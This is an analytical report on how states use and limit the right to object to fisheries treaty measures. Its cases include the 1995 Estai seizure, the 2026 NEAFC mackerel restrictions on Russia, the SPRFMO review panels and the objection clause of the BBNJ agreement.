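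The EU had an argument for a larger quota, since its allocation would have cut the Spanish catch by more than 90 per cent in one year. Even the quota it set for itself was less than half of what Spanish boats had caught in 1994. But Spain had caught almost none of this fish five years earlier, so a share based on recent catches would have rewarded it for expanding quickly before there was a limit.

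### The seizure of the Estai

Canada had been preparing to act for almost a year. On 10 May 1994 it amended its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction to exclude disputes over its conservation measures against vessels in NAFO's area. Two days later its parliament passed a law allowing Canadian officers to enforce such measures there. On 3 March 1995 the government issued regulations prohibiting Spanish and Portuguese vessels from fishing for Greenland halibut.

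Six days later Canadian officers boarded the Spanish trawler Estai outside the 200-mile line, seized the ship and arrested its master. They released the master on 12 March for bail of 8,000 Canadian dollars and the ship on 15 March for a bond of 500,000.

Canada relied on its own law because the EU, having objected, was not bound by its NAFO allocation. Spain sued at the International Court of Justice on 28 March. In December 1998 the Court ruled that it had no jurisdiction because of Canada's new declaration, so it never decided whether the seizure was lawful.

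The trawler's owners and captain also lost in Canada's courts. A trial judge awarded them damages, but the Federal Court of Appeal reversed the award in January 2007. Ruling only on Canadian law, the court held that parliament had intended Canada to enforce conservation measures in NAFO's area whether or not NAFO's members had agreed on them.

Canada and the EU reached a settlement in April 1995. Canada agreed that from 1 May it would stop singling out Spanish and Portuguese vessels. The two sides agreed to propose stricter controls to NAFO together, and in the meantime to put independent observers on all their vessels in the NAFO area. The EU set its 1995 quota at about 19 per cent of the total. This was about 50 per cent more than its first allocation, but little more than a quarter of what it had claimed. In September, NAFO approved a formula for dividing the stock.

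Some in the Spanish industry thought the EU had given up too much. In *Area Cova and Others v Council*, a case before the EU's Court of First Instance, the applicants sought compensation for their losses and argued that the Council of the EU should have objected to the 27,000-tonne total as well. The court disagreed, reasoning that a limit that protected the stock also served fishermen in the long term, and that the Council could take good relations with Canada into account. As the case shows, governments may object even to a limit they think is sensible, because their own industry may hold them responsible for not objecting.

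Canada got most of what it wanted on quotas, but it had to use force against a member that was acting within the treaty. The settlement left the right to object in place, and NAFO's members did not narrow that right until a treaty reform took effect in 2017.

### How much of the decline do objections explain?

The region's best-known collapse was that of northern cod, off Newfoundland and Labrador. Canada closed its fishery for this stock in July 1992. Objections cannot have been the main cause, because most of these fish lived inside Canada's 200-mile zone, where NAFO's quotas did not apply. Canadian boats took most of the catch there under quotas that their own government had set too high. Government scientists had overestimated the stock during the 1980s, partly because trawlers could still find dense schools of cod while the total number was falling.

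European fishing outside the line could still do harm, because cod caught there could no longer spawn or be caught by Canadian boats. This loss mattered more as the stock shrank. Objections are a more plausible cause of decline for stocks that spent much of their time on the outer Grand Banks, where European fleets could take a larger share of the total.

The timing suggests that objections were not the main cause of the boom in Greenland halibut catches. The Spanish catch grew between 1989 and 1994, before NAFO had a quota for this stock that the EU could have objected to. The absence of a limit allowed the boom, and the EU's objection then prolonged high catches after NAFO set one.

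The effects of misreporting are harder to separate from those of objections. Canada accused Spanish and Portuguese vessels of misreporting their catches in 1993 and 1994, and their authorities of failing to punish them effectively. An objection lets a member set a higher quota, but it does not permit vessels to hide their catches. Any vessels that were hiding their catches might have exceeded NAFO's quotas even if the EU had accepted all of them. False reports also mislead scientists, who then recommend catches that are too high for everyone.

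The negotiators agreed to put observers on board and left the right to object unchanged, so they evidently thought that enforcement mattered at least as much as that right. Their settlement is also a reason not to blame objections for every tonne caught above a quota. Objections added only what the European fleets caught beyond what they would have caught under formally binding quotas, and with weak inspection that amount may have been small.

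### How the mackerel quotas for 2026 broke down

The dispute over Northeast Atlantic mackerel is also about shares. Six coastal states claim part of the stock: the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland. Russia fishes it too, although a European Commission spokesperson told Inside Climate News, for *Europe Opens a New Front in the Mackerel Wars*, that mackerel do not occur in Russian waters.

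The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises these governments on fish stocks. Its *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) recommended that fleets catch no more than 174,357 tonnes in 2026, about 70 per cent below the previous year's advice.

In November 2025 the EU proposed a total catch in line with this advice at the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), but most members opposed it, according to the European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025). The British government said the coastal states had to agree on the total in their own talks first.

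Four of them (the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom) did so a month later, without the EU, Greenland or Russia. Their *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (UK government, 2025) set the total at 299,010 tonnes and allowed each party to exceed its quota by up to 10 per cent, with the excess deducted from the next year's quota.

The tonnages in this table are partly calculated from percentages in that agreement and in a February 2026 letter from the European Commission (2026) to a fisheries advisory council.

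| Figure for 2026 | Tonnes | Compared with the scientific advice |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific advice for all fleets | 174,357 | – |
| Total set by the four parties | 299,010 | 71% above |
| The four parties' own quotas (79.45% of that total) | 237,563 | 36% above |
| All coastal states' quotas (about 108% of that total) | About 323,000 | 85% above |
| Coastal states' quotas plus Russia's | About 390,000 | 124% above |

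For 2026, Russia cut the mackerel quota it sets itself by 39 per cent, from 110,000 tonnes in earlier years to 67,548 tonnes. The European Commission still called this a unilateral increase, because it amounted to 22.5 per cent of the total allowable catch, almost five times Russia's share in 2004. SeafoodSource's *North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission continues steps to address Russian mackerel fishing* says it is unclear which total the percentage refers to, since NEAFC had not agreed on one. Russia's quota is almost exactly 22.5 per cent of the four parties' total.

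The coastal states met again in March 2026 and made no progress on sharing the mackerel stock, according to the European Commission's *Commission regrets lack of progress in coastal states consultations on mackerel* (2026).

### A ban on helping the objector

The EU had meanwhile taken a proposal about Russia's fishing to NEAFC. By late June every member except Russia had adopted it. Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026), a reprint of the European Commission's statement, describes two rules:

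- Russia may catch no more than 1,495 tonnes of mackerel in international waters.
- Vessels of the other members may not refuel Russian fishing vessels that exceed this limit, or tranship from them, which means taking their catch on board at sea.

Russia objected, so the first rule does not bind it. The second rule binds the other members, and Russia's objection cannot release them from it. Each of them can decide what its own ships may do, and can stop selling fuel to Russia without Russia's consent.

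The EU, the United Kingdom and Iceland also apply the restrictions in their own waters and close their ports to vessels carrying Russian mackerel caught above the limit.

The ban works by making the catch more expensive. Trawler crews usually want to unload their fish and refuel without sailing home, so they can spend more of the season fishing. Russian vessels can still catch mackerel under Russia's own quota, but they have to bring Russian support ships, get help from countries outside NEAFC or sail to a port that will accept them.

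The method also depends on the other members staying united. If two of them had also objected, the measure would have been void for everyone. That had seemed possible a few months earlier. Europêche's *Fresh approach needed to shared fisheries management in Northeast Atlantic* (2025), a statement by the EU fishing industry, complained that some delegations had openly supported Russia at the November meeting.

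Like the American sanctions over whaling, the ban pressures a state over conduct that the treaty allows. But the fisheries commission itself decided on the ban, and the services its members withhold directly support the fishing they object to. The ban is also much less dangerous than boarding another country's trawler.

### Where the pressure is weak

NEAFC had already tried limiting port services to protect redfish in the Irminger Sea, between Greenland and Iceland. Russian vessels fished for redfish there despite earlier bans. The European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries face significant challenges in conservation and control* (2024) reports that the limits on port services had "not proven to be restrictive". The EU then closed its ports to Russian vessels that fished this stock and urged other members to do the same. The mackerel measure denies port access from the start, but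 only for the members that have chosen to adopt it in their own waters.

Norway, the Faroe Islands and Greenland had not joined them when the measure took effect. Norway already restricts Russian fishing vessels for security reasons and bars those of two large companies altogether. Other Russian fishing vessels may still use the ports of Tromsø, Båtsfjord and Kirkenes, according to Vagner (2026), in *Макрель, а в перспективе – треска*, an article for Radio Svoboda, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's Russian service.

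Russian vessels can also tranship to each other. The European Commission estimates that they carry out more than 100 transhipments a year in NEAFC's area without proper monitoring. A general ban on transhipment would make this harder, but the EU found no support for one in November 2025. The Commission itself says the mackerel measure is "not sufficient" to stop unsustainable fishing.

Members are also less willing to apply pressure when it would hurt their own industries. The EU planned to ban imports of Russian whitefish, such as cod, in a package of sanctions over the war in Ukraine. Germany and Portugal, which have large plants that process this fish, opposed the ban, and the EU left it out of the package it adopted on 23 July 2026. Refusing to refuel Russian mackerel boats costs the EU much less, mainly some lost business for its ports and supply ships.

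### Results so far

The measure took effect on 28 August 2026. Fish Focus' *NEAFC measures to curb unsustainable Russian mackerel fishing* (2026), citing a European Commission release, reports that the EU had applied it since 3 July and refused port entry to fishing vessels during the summer. The release does not give the number of vessels or Russia's catch. The refusals show that the EU is enforcing the ban, but Russia's fleet may have landed the same fish elsewhere.

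Konstantin Drevetnyak, who heads a fishing association in northern Russia, complained that 1,495 tonnes "can hardly be called a quota", as quoted by Inside Climate News. Russia did not leave NEAFC, and it took part in the annual meeting in November 2026. There, the head of its delegation, Kirill Kolonchin, blamed the members' refusal to coordinate for the continuing lack of a deal on quota shares, according to a Murmansk news agency (Sedova 2026, *Российская делегация участвует в сессии международной комиссии по рыболовству в Северо-восточной Атлантике*).

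The scientific outlook improved soon after the measure began. On 30 September, ICES advised a catch of just under 352,000 tonnes for 2027, twice the figure for 2026, because the spawning stock was now above the precautionary limit (Jonassen (2026), in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*). The improvement was probably due to new information about the stock rather than less fishing by Russia, since the measure had been in force for only a month and the coastal states had set quotas for the whole year far above the advice.

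NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) describes the same advice as an 11 per cent cut. The two reports can both be right if this one compares the advice with the expected 2026 catch, which would then be about 395,000 tonnes. That is close to the sum of all the quotas, including Russia's, and more than double what the scientists had recommended.

### Was the limit fair?

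Jonny Hughes of the Blue Marine Foundation called the limit "a pretty obvious quota grab". He said Russia had historically taken 20 to 22 per cent of the catch, so its share had not suddenly grown, while the United Kingdom had increased its own share by 10 per cent. The European Commission replied that the measure gives no Russian quota to anyone else and applies only in international waters. It described the 1,495 tonnes, which is exactly half a per cent of the four parties' total, as a "stock protection reserve level".

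The reply is correct but incomplete. The other members could benefit without transferring Russia's quota, because any fish that Russia leaves in the sea reduces the damage done by their own quotas. The coastal states were asking Russia for a sacrifice that they had not made themselves. Even if Russia caught only 1,495 tonnes and the coastal states kept to their quotas, the total catch would be about 324,000 tonnes, still 86 per cent above the advice for 2026.

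Russia is poorly placed to make this objection, because its quota came on top of everyone else's and made the overfishing worse. It also has a weaker claim than the coastal states if mackerel do not enter its waters. These points could justify giving Russia a smaller share, but not almost none. The four parties' total was 48 per cent below the previous year's. The same cut to Russia's earlier 110,000 tonnes would have left it about 57,000 tonnes. That is roughly 10,000 tonnes less than Russia chose for itself, and 38 times what the other members allowed it in international waters.

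## Does independent review of objections restrain the objecting state?

Independent review has restrained objectors in the South Pacific, where the fisheries treaty sends every objection to a panel of experts. Members have objected three times, each time over their own share of the jack mackerel catch. No panel accepted the tonnage the objector claimed, and none let an objector exceed the overall catch limit. But Russia persuaded two panels that the commission had discriminated against it, and Russia's latest dispute was over only 2,803 tonnes.

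### How Article 17 works

The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO) began in 2012, when its treaty came into force. Under its *Convention on the Conservation and Management of High Seas Fishery Resources* (2023), each party has a seat on the commission, whose rules apply on the high seas. A coastal state can also agree to apply those rules in its own waters, as Chile does for jack mackerel.

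Members first try to reach consensus. If the chair decides that they have exhausted all efforts, a three-quarters majority can adopt a measure, and a member that disagrees can object under Article 17. The SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2023) and its two predecessors describe the procedure.

1. The member has 60 days from the notification of the measure to object.
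2. It must explain its grounds in detail, and the treaty permits only two. Either the measure unjustifiably discriminates against that member, or it is inconsistent with the convention, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea or the UN Fish Stocks Agreement.
3. At the same time, the member must adopt an alternative measure that is equivalent in effect and starts on the same date.
4. A review panel follows automatically. The objector appoints one expert, the commission's chair appoints another, and the two sides agree on a third, who presides. If two members object on the same grounds, one panel of five hears both cases.
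5. Other members can make written and oral submissions.
6. The panel has 45 days to report whether the grounds are justified and whether the alternative measure is equivalent. The objector and the organisation share the costs.

Unlike an objector under the whaling convention, a member that objects has to defend both its reason for objecting and its substitute measure before experts, and it chooses only one of those experts on its own.

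All three panels reported within 45 days of their formation. The cases took between 69 and 82 days from the date of the objection.

### What binds the objector afterwards

While the panel reviews an objection, the measure binds the objecting state except on the points it has challenged. In 2023 Russia challenged only its own share, so the total allowable catch still applied to it. Annex II of the convention sets out what happens next, which depends on the panel's findings.

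| Panel's finding | Result for the objector |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, with an equivalent alternative measure | Its own alternative measure applies |
| Discrimination, with an alternative measure that would be equivalent after changes | The alternative measure applies with the panel's changes |
| Discrimination, with an alternative measure that is not equivalent | The panel recommends a different one |
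| Inconsistency with the convention or the law of the sea | The commission holds an extraordinary meeting |
| Neither ground, and no equivalent alternative measure | The original measure applies |

The panel adjusts a discriminatory measure for the objector alone, because the measure may be sound for the other members, but an unlawful measure goes back to the commission because it is a problem for every member.

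The panel's changes and substitutes are recommendations. It has no inspectors or patrol ships, so it relies on the objecting state's government to hold its fleet to the recommended limit.

### Russia's objection in 2013

SPRFMO's first measure on jack mackerel was an emergency response to a stock that had fallen to an estimated 11 per cent of its unfished size by the end of 2010. The commission limited the 2013 catch to 360,000 tonnes, divided it according to the catches that members had reported for 2010, and gave Russia no share (SPRFMO Review Panel, *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel*, 2013).

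Russia had reported 41,315 tonnes for 2010, all from one ship, the Lafayette. French officials who inspected it in Papeete that January found no fishing gear on board and concluded that it was a former oil tanker that processed other vessels' fish. Peru's records showed that four Peruvian vessels had transferred 31,275 tonnes to it that year. The commission therefore left the Russian figure out of its calculation.

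Russia objected and set itself a limit of 19,944 tonnes, the quota it would have received based on its reported catch. It promised to stop fishing if the catch by all fleets reached 360,000 tonnes.

The panel could not establish where the rest of the Lafayette's fish had come from. It found the measure lawful and said that using 2010 as the base year might well be justified in most circumstances. But nobody had given a convincing reason for leaving Russia, which had a long history in this fishery, with no fish while other members gained from its absence. The panel therefore found that the measure unjustifiably discriminated against Russia, though it accepted that the commission had not planned this result.

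The panel then had to decide what an equivalent substitute would be. New Zealand argued that none could exist, because any tonnage for Russia would either raise the 360,000-tonne total or reduce what others could catch. The panel rejected this, since the treaty lets members object to decisions about shares. But it held that an equivalent measure should avoid conflict with both the total and the other members' shares, and that Russia's 19,944 tonnes did not. It recommended that Russia fish only once the other fleets seemed likely to leave part of the total uncaught, and stop as soon as the total was reached.

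Russia had won its discrimination claim but gained only the right to catch whatever other fleets left unused under the limit. It accepted the recommendation in August 2013. All fleets together reported catching 353,123 tonnes that year, 6,877 tonnes under the limit. Russia gained more in 2014, when the commission gave it an allocation of 13,445 tonnes.

### Ecuador's objection in 2018

Ecuador wanted to start a jack mackerel fishery on the high seas. Its share for 2018 was 1,377 tonnes, and it said even a single vessel would need 6,500 tonnes to be viable. At a 2017 meeting, which Ecuador missed because of the effects of an earthquake, members had set the percentage shares for several years ahead. When Ecuador asked for 6,500 tonnes the following year, the commission adopted the old percentages by 13 votes to 1. Ecuador objected on both permitted grounds, and the SPRFMO Review Panel rejected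 both. The panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2018) gives the fullest account of what those grounds mean.

The convention lists ten criteria for sharing out a catch, including past catches and the interests of developing states, but does not rank them. The panel concluded that the commission has wide discretion, and that an objector needs compelling evidence to show that a decision exceeds it, for example by relying on a single criterion. Ecuador claimed that the commission had considered only past catches. But the commission had given Ecuador its first share in 2015, although Ecuador had never caught jack mackerel on the high seas.

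Discrimination "in form or in fact" covers openly unequal treatment, unfair procedure, and rules that look neutral but have a discriminatory result. An objector does not have to prove bad faith. It could show unfair procedure by pointing to clearly different treatment of members in a similar position, or to unreasonable demands the commission made only of it. The panel found neither, because the commission had considered Ecuador's requests even though they arrived late.

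A small share could become discriminatory if the commission refused for years to increase it without good reason. The panel thought it was too early to say this had happened to Ecuador, which had held a share only since 2015. Ecuador's being a developing state was not enough to show discrimination either, since many other members with shares were also developing states.

Ecuador's alternative measure also failed. Ecuador proposed to take the extra 5,123 tonnes from what it called a reserve of 58,418 tonnes, the difference between the limit for the whole stock and the limit for the area where the commission's measure applied. The panel explained that members had set this tonnage aside for catches in Peru's and Ecuador's own waters. Ecuador's plan would have raised the limit on the high seas without guaranteeing that catches in those waters would fall by the same amount.

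*Memorandum to assist the 2023 Review Panel*, by the commission's chair and its executive secretary (Molledo and Loveridge, 2023), reports that Ecuador caught no jack mackerel on the high seas in 2018. Ecuador had transferred its whole quota to Chile on 2 March, almost four weeks before it objected, so the panel's decision was not the reason.

Ecuador later got more through negotiation than it had asked for in its objection. In 2020 it agreed to apply the measure in its own waters, and the commission raised Ecuador's share to 1.2638 per cent of the limit for the whole stock, or about 8,600 tonnes that year. The increase came from the amount set aside for coastal waters, the source Ecuador had wanted to use in 2018. The new measure referred to the panel's suggestions for meeting Ecuador's wishes, so the failed objection may have helped. But Ecuador did not build up a fishery. In 2022 it transferred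 nearly all its quota to others and caught five tonnes.

### Russia's objection in 2023

By 2023 the stock had recovered, and the commission raised the total for the measure's area by 20 per cent, to 981,833 tonnes. It also gave Chile a larger percentage and allotted 1,100 tonnes each to Belize, the Cook Islands and Panama. To offset these increases, it cut every other member's percentage by about 7.91 per cent, which reduced Russia's from 3.2825 to 3.0230 per cent. The measure passed by 13 votes to 3, with China, Peru and Russia against.

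Russia's tonnage still rose, because the total had grown by more than Russia's percentage had shrunk. Russia objected that its tonnage should have risen by the full 20 per cent.

| Russia's jack mackerel | Tonnes | Compared with the 2022 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for 2022 | 29,543 | – |
| Catch in 2022 | 27,043 | 8.5% lower |
| Limit for 2023 in the measure | 32,649 | 10.5% higher |
| Limit for 2023 recommended by the panel | 33,974 | 15% higher |
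| Limit for 2023 claimed by Russia | 35,452 | 20% higher |

China objected ten days after Russia but withdrew its objection on 2 June, more than three weeks before the hearing. It had little at stake because it had caught no jack mackerel in 2022 and had transferred most of its quota to others.

Russia argued that the commission could not reduce Russia's percentage share without Russia's consent. The SPRFMO Review Panel found no basis for this in the treaty and pointed out that such a rule would prevent any change in the shares. The panel also found the measure lawful.

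The commission applied the same percentage cut to members with active fleets and to members that mostly transferred their quotas. This did not settle whether it had discriminated, because treating different members alike can also be unfair. The commission had not explained why it chose a single percentage, so the panel felt unable to judge the result and examined the procedure instead.

Members had negotiated for five days over percentages meant to last ten years. Only six of them had made significant catches since 2017, and three of those six voted against the measure. The ten other members that voted all supported it, although they had no quota or had transferred it instead of making significant catches themselves. The panel concluded that the commission had paid too little attention to the concerns of Russia and members like it, and that this hurried process was unjustifiable discrimination.

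The panel rejected Russia's 35,452 tonnes as too great a risk to the total and to the other members' allocations. Instead it recommended a rise of 15 per cent, to 33,974 tonnes, for 2023 only. It took the 15 per cent from a standing instruction Russia had cited, under which SPRFMO's scientists are to limit changes in the total catch to 15 per cent a year.

That instruction covers the combined catch of all fleets and does not specify how much any one member's share should rise. The panel gave a principled reason for its recommended limit, but the result looks much like splitting the difference, since it is within 80 tonnes of the midpoint between the measure's figure and Russia's.

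Russia's 2022 catch suggests that the additional 1,325 tonnes had little practical value. Its fleet would have had to catch about 21 per cent more than it did that year just to reach the limit in the original measure.

### Did the panels limit the damage?

The 2023 review cut the gap between Russia's figure and the commission's by about half. Russia had claimed 2,803 tonnes more than the measure allowed, or 0.3 per cent of the total, and the panel allowed 1,325 of those tonnes. Without a panel, Russia could have kept to its own figure, as it has done with mackerel in the Northeast Atlantic.

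Russia still benefited from objecting. It received more than the commission had voted to give it, in return for some legal work and a share of the panel's costs. Members that accepted the same cut without objecting received nothing extra.

This remedy works only if few members use it. If every member that took the 7.91 per cent cut had instead received a 15 per cent rise in tonnage, the allocations would have exceeded the limit by about 10,600 tonnes, or 1.1 per cent. A panel facing many objectors would need another solution. The 2018 panel thought a panel could recommend an extraordinary meeting of the commission instead of setting new shares itself.

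The prospect of review may also discourage objections. SPRFMO's web page *Article 17* lists only the three objections described here. Peru voted against the jack mackerel measures of 2020, 2022 and 2023 without objecting to any. The European Community, by contrast, objected dozens of times in the Northwest Atlantic. But SPRFMO's members also had less reason to object, because the stock was recovering and the total catch limit nearly tripled between 2013 and 2023.

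Fleets have still exceeded the limit for the whole stock, because Peru has never agreed to apply the measures in its own waters. In 2022 the total catch was 959,028 tonnes, 6.6 per cent above the limit, even though the fleets in the measure's area stayed within their own limit. The excess was 21 times the tonnage that Russia and the commission disagreed about in 2023. A panel cannot address the excess, because Peru does not need to object to a rule that does not apply in its waters.

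### The trouble with an equivalent substitute

New Zealand's argument in 2013 showed a difficulty with requiring equivalent measures. If a substitute measure must leave both the total catch and every other state's tonnage unchanged, no fish are left for the objector. A strictly equivalent measure would then be as unwelcome to the objector as the original, and the right to object would be of little use.

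The panels avoided this problem by being somewhat lenient. In 2013 they let Russia catch whatever the other members did not. In 2023, Russia's new limit and the other members' allocations added up to 1,325 tonnes more than the total allowed. The panel accepted this because Russia often left part of its quota uncaught and would have to stop fishing if the total was at risk of being exceeded. That risk was reasonable for such a small amount of fish, but it would be reckless with a fleet large enough to take a third of the catch.

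If the whaling convention had contained Article 17 in 1982, Norway would have needed a substitute equivalent to the moratorium's catch limit of zero. No commercial hunt could have met that test, even before a lenient panel. Norway could have argued that the moratorium was inconsistent with the convention because it ignored the condition of individual stocks. If the panel had agreed, the question would have gone back to a commission in which more than three quarters of those voting had just supported the moratorium. If the panel had disagreed, Norway would have had to obey the moratorium or leave the convention. Either way, it could not have counted on the indefinite exemption it has used since 1993.

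### Could a panel hold a state with more at stake?

The South Pacific cases suggest that the procedure is fair. Panels twice ruled partly for Russia, so a government can expect a real hearing even when most members have voted against it. The experts Russia appointed also signed the findings that rejected its claimed tonnages. A powerful state might accept such a panel more readily than a judgement by its rivals, such as the American certifications of whaling countries.

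They are much weaker evidence of what a panel can make a government do. Russia gave up very little by accepting the recommendations. It refused the other members' limit on Northeast Atlantic mackerel, where it faced no automatic panel, but it also had a larger fishery to defend there and much worse relations with the other members. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of Russia's restraint in the South Pacific was due to review.

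Japan's whaling is a better test, because an independent court ruled against a programme that mattered to the government. Japan obeyed the 2014 judgment but then made sure another such lawsuit would be much harder to bring.

Article 17 also prevents a government from objecting because it believes that a lawful and even-handed measure would ruin an important industry or endanger its security. The government would have to present its complaint as one about discrimination or illegality, the only two permitted grounds. If the panel rejected that claim, the government would have to choose between accepting the measure and leaving the convention.

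Review also takes time, and until the panel reports, fishing continues and the objector follows its own alternative measure. By the panel's hearing in late June 2023, fleets had caught about 67 per cent of the year's limit for the whole stock. A few weeks of extra fishing by Russia could do little harm to a recovering stock of jack mackerel. But if an objector's conduct could cause serious and irreversible harm within weeks, even a panel that met its 45-day deadline might report too late.

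## Would a treaty do better with narrower objection rights, or with none?

Narrower objection rights are probably better than unlimited ones, provided that someone other than the objector can judge whether an objection meets the treaty's conditions. The case for having no objection right is less clear, because treaties without one often let members veto the most sensitive decisions. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer binds dissenters, but it also gave governments unusually strong reasons to remain members.

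### What the review conferences asked for

At the first review conference on the UN Fish Stocks Agreement, in May 2006, the conservation union IUCN called for abolishing the clauses that let states opt out of measures, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN talks. The conference instead recommended that regional fisheries bodies constrain what a state does after opting out. It said these bodies should have rules against undermining conservation and clear procedures for settling disputes, and that the state should describe the alternative measures it would apply in the meantime.

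The 2016 conference asked for alternative measures "with equivalent effect", as quoted by Global Tuna Alliance, Tuna Protection Alliance and WWF. This was stricter than asking a state only to describe an alternative, which could achieve very little. In 2023 some delegations wanted treaties to require a clear rationale for objections and to allow them only in specific circumstances, according to the United Nations (2023) conference report. One delegation warned against imposing the same decision rules on every commission.

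These recommendations do not bind the commissions. Two reviews of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission advised it to change its objection procedure, and the second called it "inconsistent with international best practice". In 2015 the commission asked how its treaty could require a justification for objections, but in 2024 the treaty still did not require one.

Members often explain their objections anyway, as India and Somalia did in 2026, so a duty to give reasons may change little by itself. Schatz argues that duties to give reasons and adopt substitute measures are legally little more than formalities unless someone reviews the objection, though they may have political effects.

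In 2007 an independent panel of experts went further, arguing in a report by Michael Lodge and colleagues that no member should be able to substitute its own decision for the majority's. The panel thought a member that rejects a measure should lose access to the fish, as outsiders do under the Fish Stocks Agreement. The argument is consistent, but negotiators have been reluctant to accept it.

### The Northwest Atlantic reform

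Canada, which had seized a Spanish trawler after the EU's objection in 1995, at first proposed to abolish objections in the Northwest Atlantic. Members could have requested a review of a measure but not opted out of it. Global Tuna Alliance, Tuna Protection Alliance and WWF report that the negotiators dropped this proposal because they considered an objection procedure essential. In the South Pacific, the chair of the treaty talks put a similar clause in a draft, and the negotiators also replaced it.

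The Northwest Atlantic members agreed on a narrower right in 2007. The reform took effect on 18 May 2017, according to a working paper from NAFO (2017). The amended treaty, published by NAFO, sets out these steps:

1. The objector must explain whether it considers the measure inconsistent with the treaty or unjustifiably discriminatory. It must also describe its alternative measures.
2. The objector may ask for a panel. If it does not, the other members can send the case to one by a simple majority in a postal vote.
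3. The panel recommends whether to keep, change or rescind the measure. It also judges whether the alternative measures fit the treaty's objective and preserve the other members' rights.
4. The commission meets within 30 days of the end of the panel's work to consider the recommendations.
5. If the dispute continues, any member can take it to a court or tribunal whose ruling is binding. In the meantime, the states in dispute must apply the panel's recommendation, unless they agree otherwise.

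The last step makes the panel more powerful than it first appears, because its recommendation, though not binding at first, becomes a temporary obligation once a member starts a binding case. Most fisheries commissions that allow objections have no dispute procedure for them, as a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca, 2009).

Some Canadians thought the reform was still too weak. One critic told the committee that the procedure could last about four years, according to another openparliament.ca transcript. The critic also said that an objector could reject the panel's findings and go on fishing, which is true until another member sues. Even then, the duty to follow the panel's recommendation ends when the measure expires, so a dispute over a one-year quota could continue after the quota has expired.

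The treaty is also less strict about alternative measures than the South Pacific one. A member's alternative measures must be consistent with the treaty's objective but need not be equivalent to the measure it rejected.

### Judgement by the other members

The North Pacific Fisheries Commission allows objections on the same two grounds and requires the objecting member to adopt an equivalent alternative measure. Under its treaty, completed in 2012, the members judge objections themselves. Any member can call a meeting to review an objection, and the commission must invite at least two non-partisan experts to give advice.

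This lets the majority that adopted a measure decide whether a complaint about it is justified. That may reassure the majority, but an objector has less reason to trust the majority's ruling than that of a panel it had helped to appoint. In the South Pacific, independent panels twice found that the commission had discriminated against Russia, a conclusion the commission might not have reached about its own decisions.

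### The Atlantic tuna protocol

In 2019 the members of the Atlantic tuna commission, ICCAT, agreed to amend their treaty. The *Protocol to amend the International Convention for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2019) says an objector would have to rely on at least one of four grounds. The first two are that the measure is inconsistent with international law, including the treaty itself, and that it discriminates unjustifiably.

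The other two grounds are much wider. A member could object because security constraints prevented it from applying the measure. It could also object because it could not practicably comply, either for lack of technical means or because it had "adopted a different approach to conservation and sustainable management". Many objectors could make that last claim. Norway, for example, could have made it about whaling, since it sets quotas using its own version of a scientific procedure.

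An objector's alternative measures would have to be at least as effective as the original measure, but the objector would have to describe them only "to the extent practicable". No panel would review the objection, and a dispute could go to arbitration only if both sides asked for it. The protocol would end the extra time that other members now get after a first objection. A measure would still become void for everyone if a majority objected.

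The protocol is not yet in force. Three quarters of the parties, about 40, must accept it. In mid-2026, ICCAT listed seven that had done so, including the EU, Japan and Norway, and three new members that count as having accepted it because they joined later. The protocol also extends the commission's work to sharks and rays, so the delay may have nothing to do with objections.

Other reforms have also been slow. The Northwest Atlantic reform took ten years to come into force, and a 2004 amendment requiring objectors in the Northeast Atlantic to give reasons and set out alternative measures was still not in force in 2024. Members that have an unlimited right to object must agree to give it up, and those that do not mind losing it may have little reason to hurry.

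### Article 23 of the high seas agreement

The drafters of a new treaty do not have this problem, but the most recent major ocean treaty still includes a right to object. That treaty, the 2023 agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, lets its parties create marine protected areas on the high seas. It reached the 60 ratifications it needed in 2025 and entered into force on 17 January 2026.

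Article 23, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2023 BBNJ Agreement* (2023), tells the parties to seek consensus first. If two thirds of those voting agree that they have exhausted all efforts, three quarters can adopt a decision. It takes effect 120 days after the meeting, and any party can object within that period. There is no extension for others to follow. The objector must rely on at least one of three grounds:

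- The decision is inconsistent with the agreement, or with the objector's rights and duties under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.
- The decision unjustifiably discriminates against it.
- It cannot practicably comply at the time, after making all reasonable efforts.

The objector must adopt alternative measures of equivalent effect "to the extent practicable". It must avoid undermining the decision, unless its rights and duties under the law of the sea make doing so essential. It must report to the next regular meeting, and periodically after that, on what it is doing.

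The expiry date is the most original part. An objection lapses unless the party renews it every three years and restates its original grounds. The secretariat sends a reminder 60 days before the objection would lapse. If the party does nothing, the decision binds it 120 days after the lapse.

Under the whaling convention, a government can keep an objection forever by doing nothing. Under Article 23's renewal rule, Norway would have had to renew its objection to the moratorium 14 times, including in 1989 and 1992, when it had suspended commercial whaling. Norway would probably have renewed it each time, but Russia might have let its unused objection lapse, since each renewal would have meant publicly defending a right to an industry it no longer had.

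The renewal requirement does little to restrain a determined government. Nobody reviews whether its grounds are justified or whether its substitute is equivalent, and the third ground depends heavily on the government's own account of what is practicable. But Iceland escaped the moratorium through a reservation, and Article 70 of the agreement, quoted by i-law, prohibits reservations unless another article expressly permits them.

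Emergency measures are a weak point. The parties can adopt them when a disaster threatens serious or irreversible harm to marine life, but the 120-day delay and the right to object appear to apply to them too. Emergency measures last two years at most, so an objection to one would never come up for renewal.

The table compares the conditions in the treaties that have narrowed the right.

| Treaty | Permitted grounds | Alternative measure | Who reviews an objection |
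|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest Atlantic | Inconsistency with the treaty, discrimination | Consistent with the treaty's objective | A panel if the objector or a majority asks, and later possibly a court |
| North Pacific | Inconsistency with the treaty or the law of the sea, discrimination | Equivalent | The members, with expert advice |
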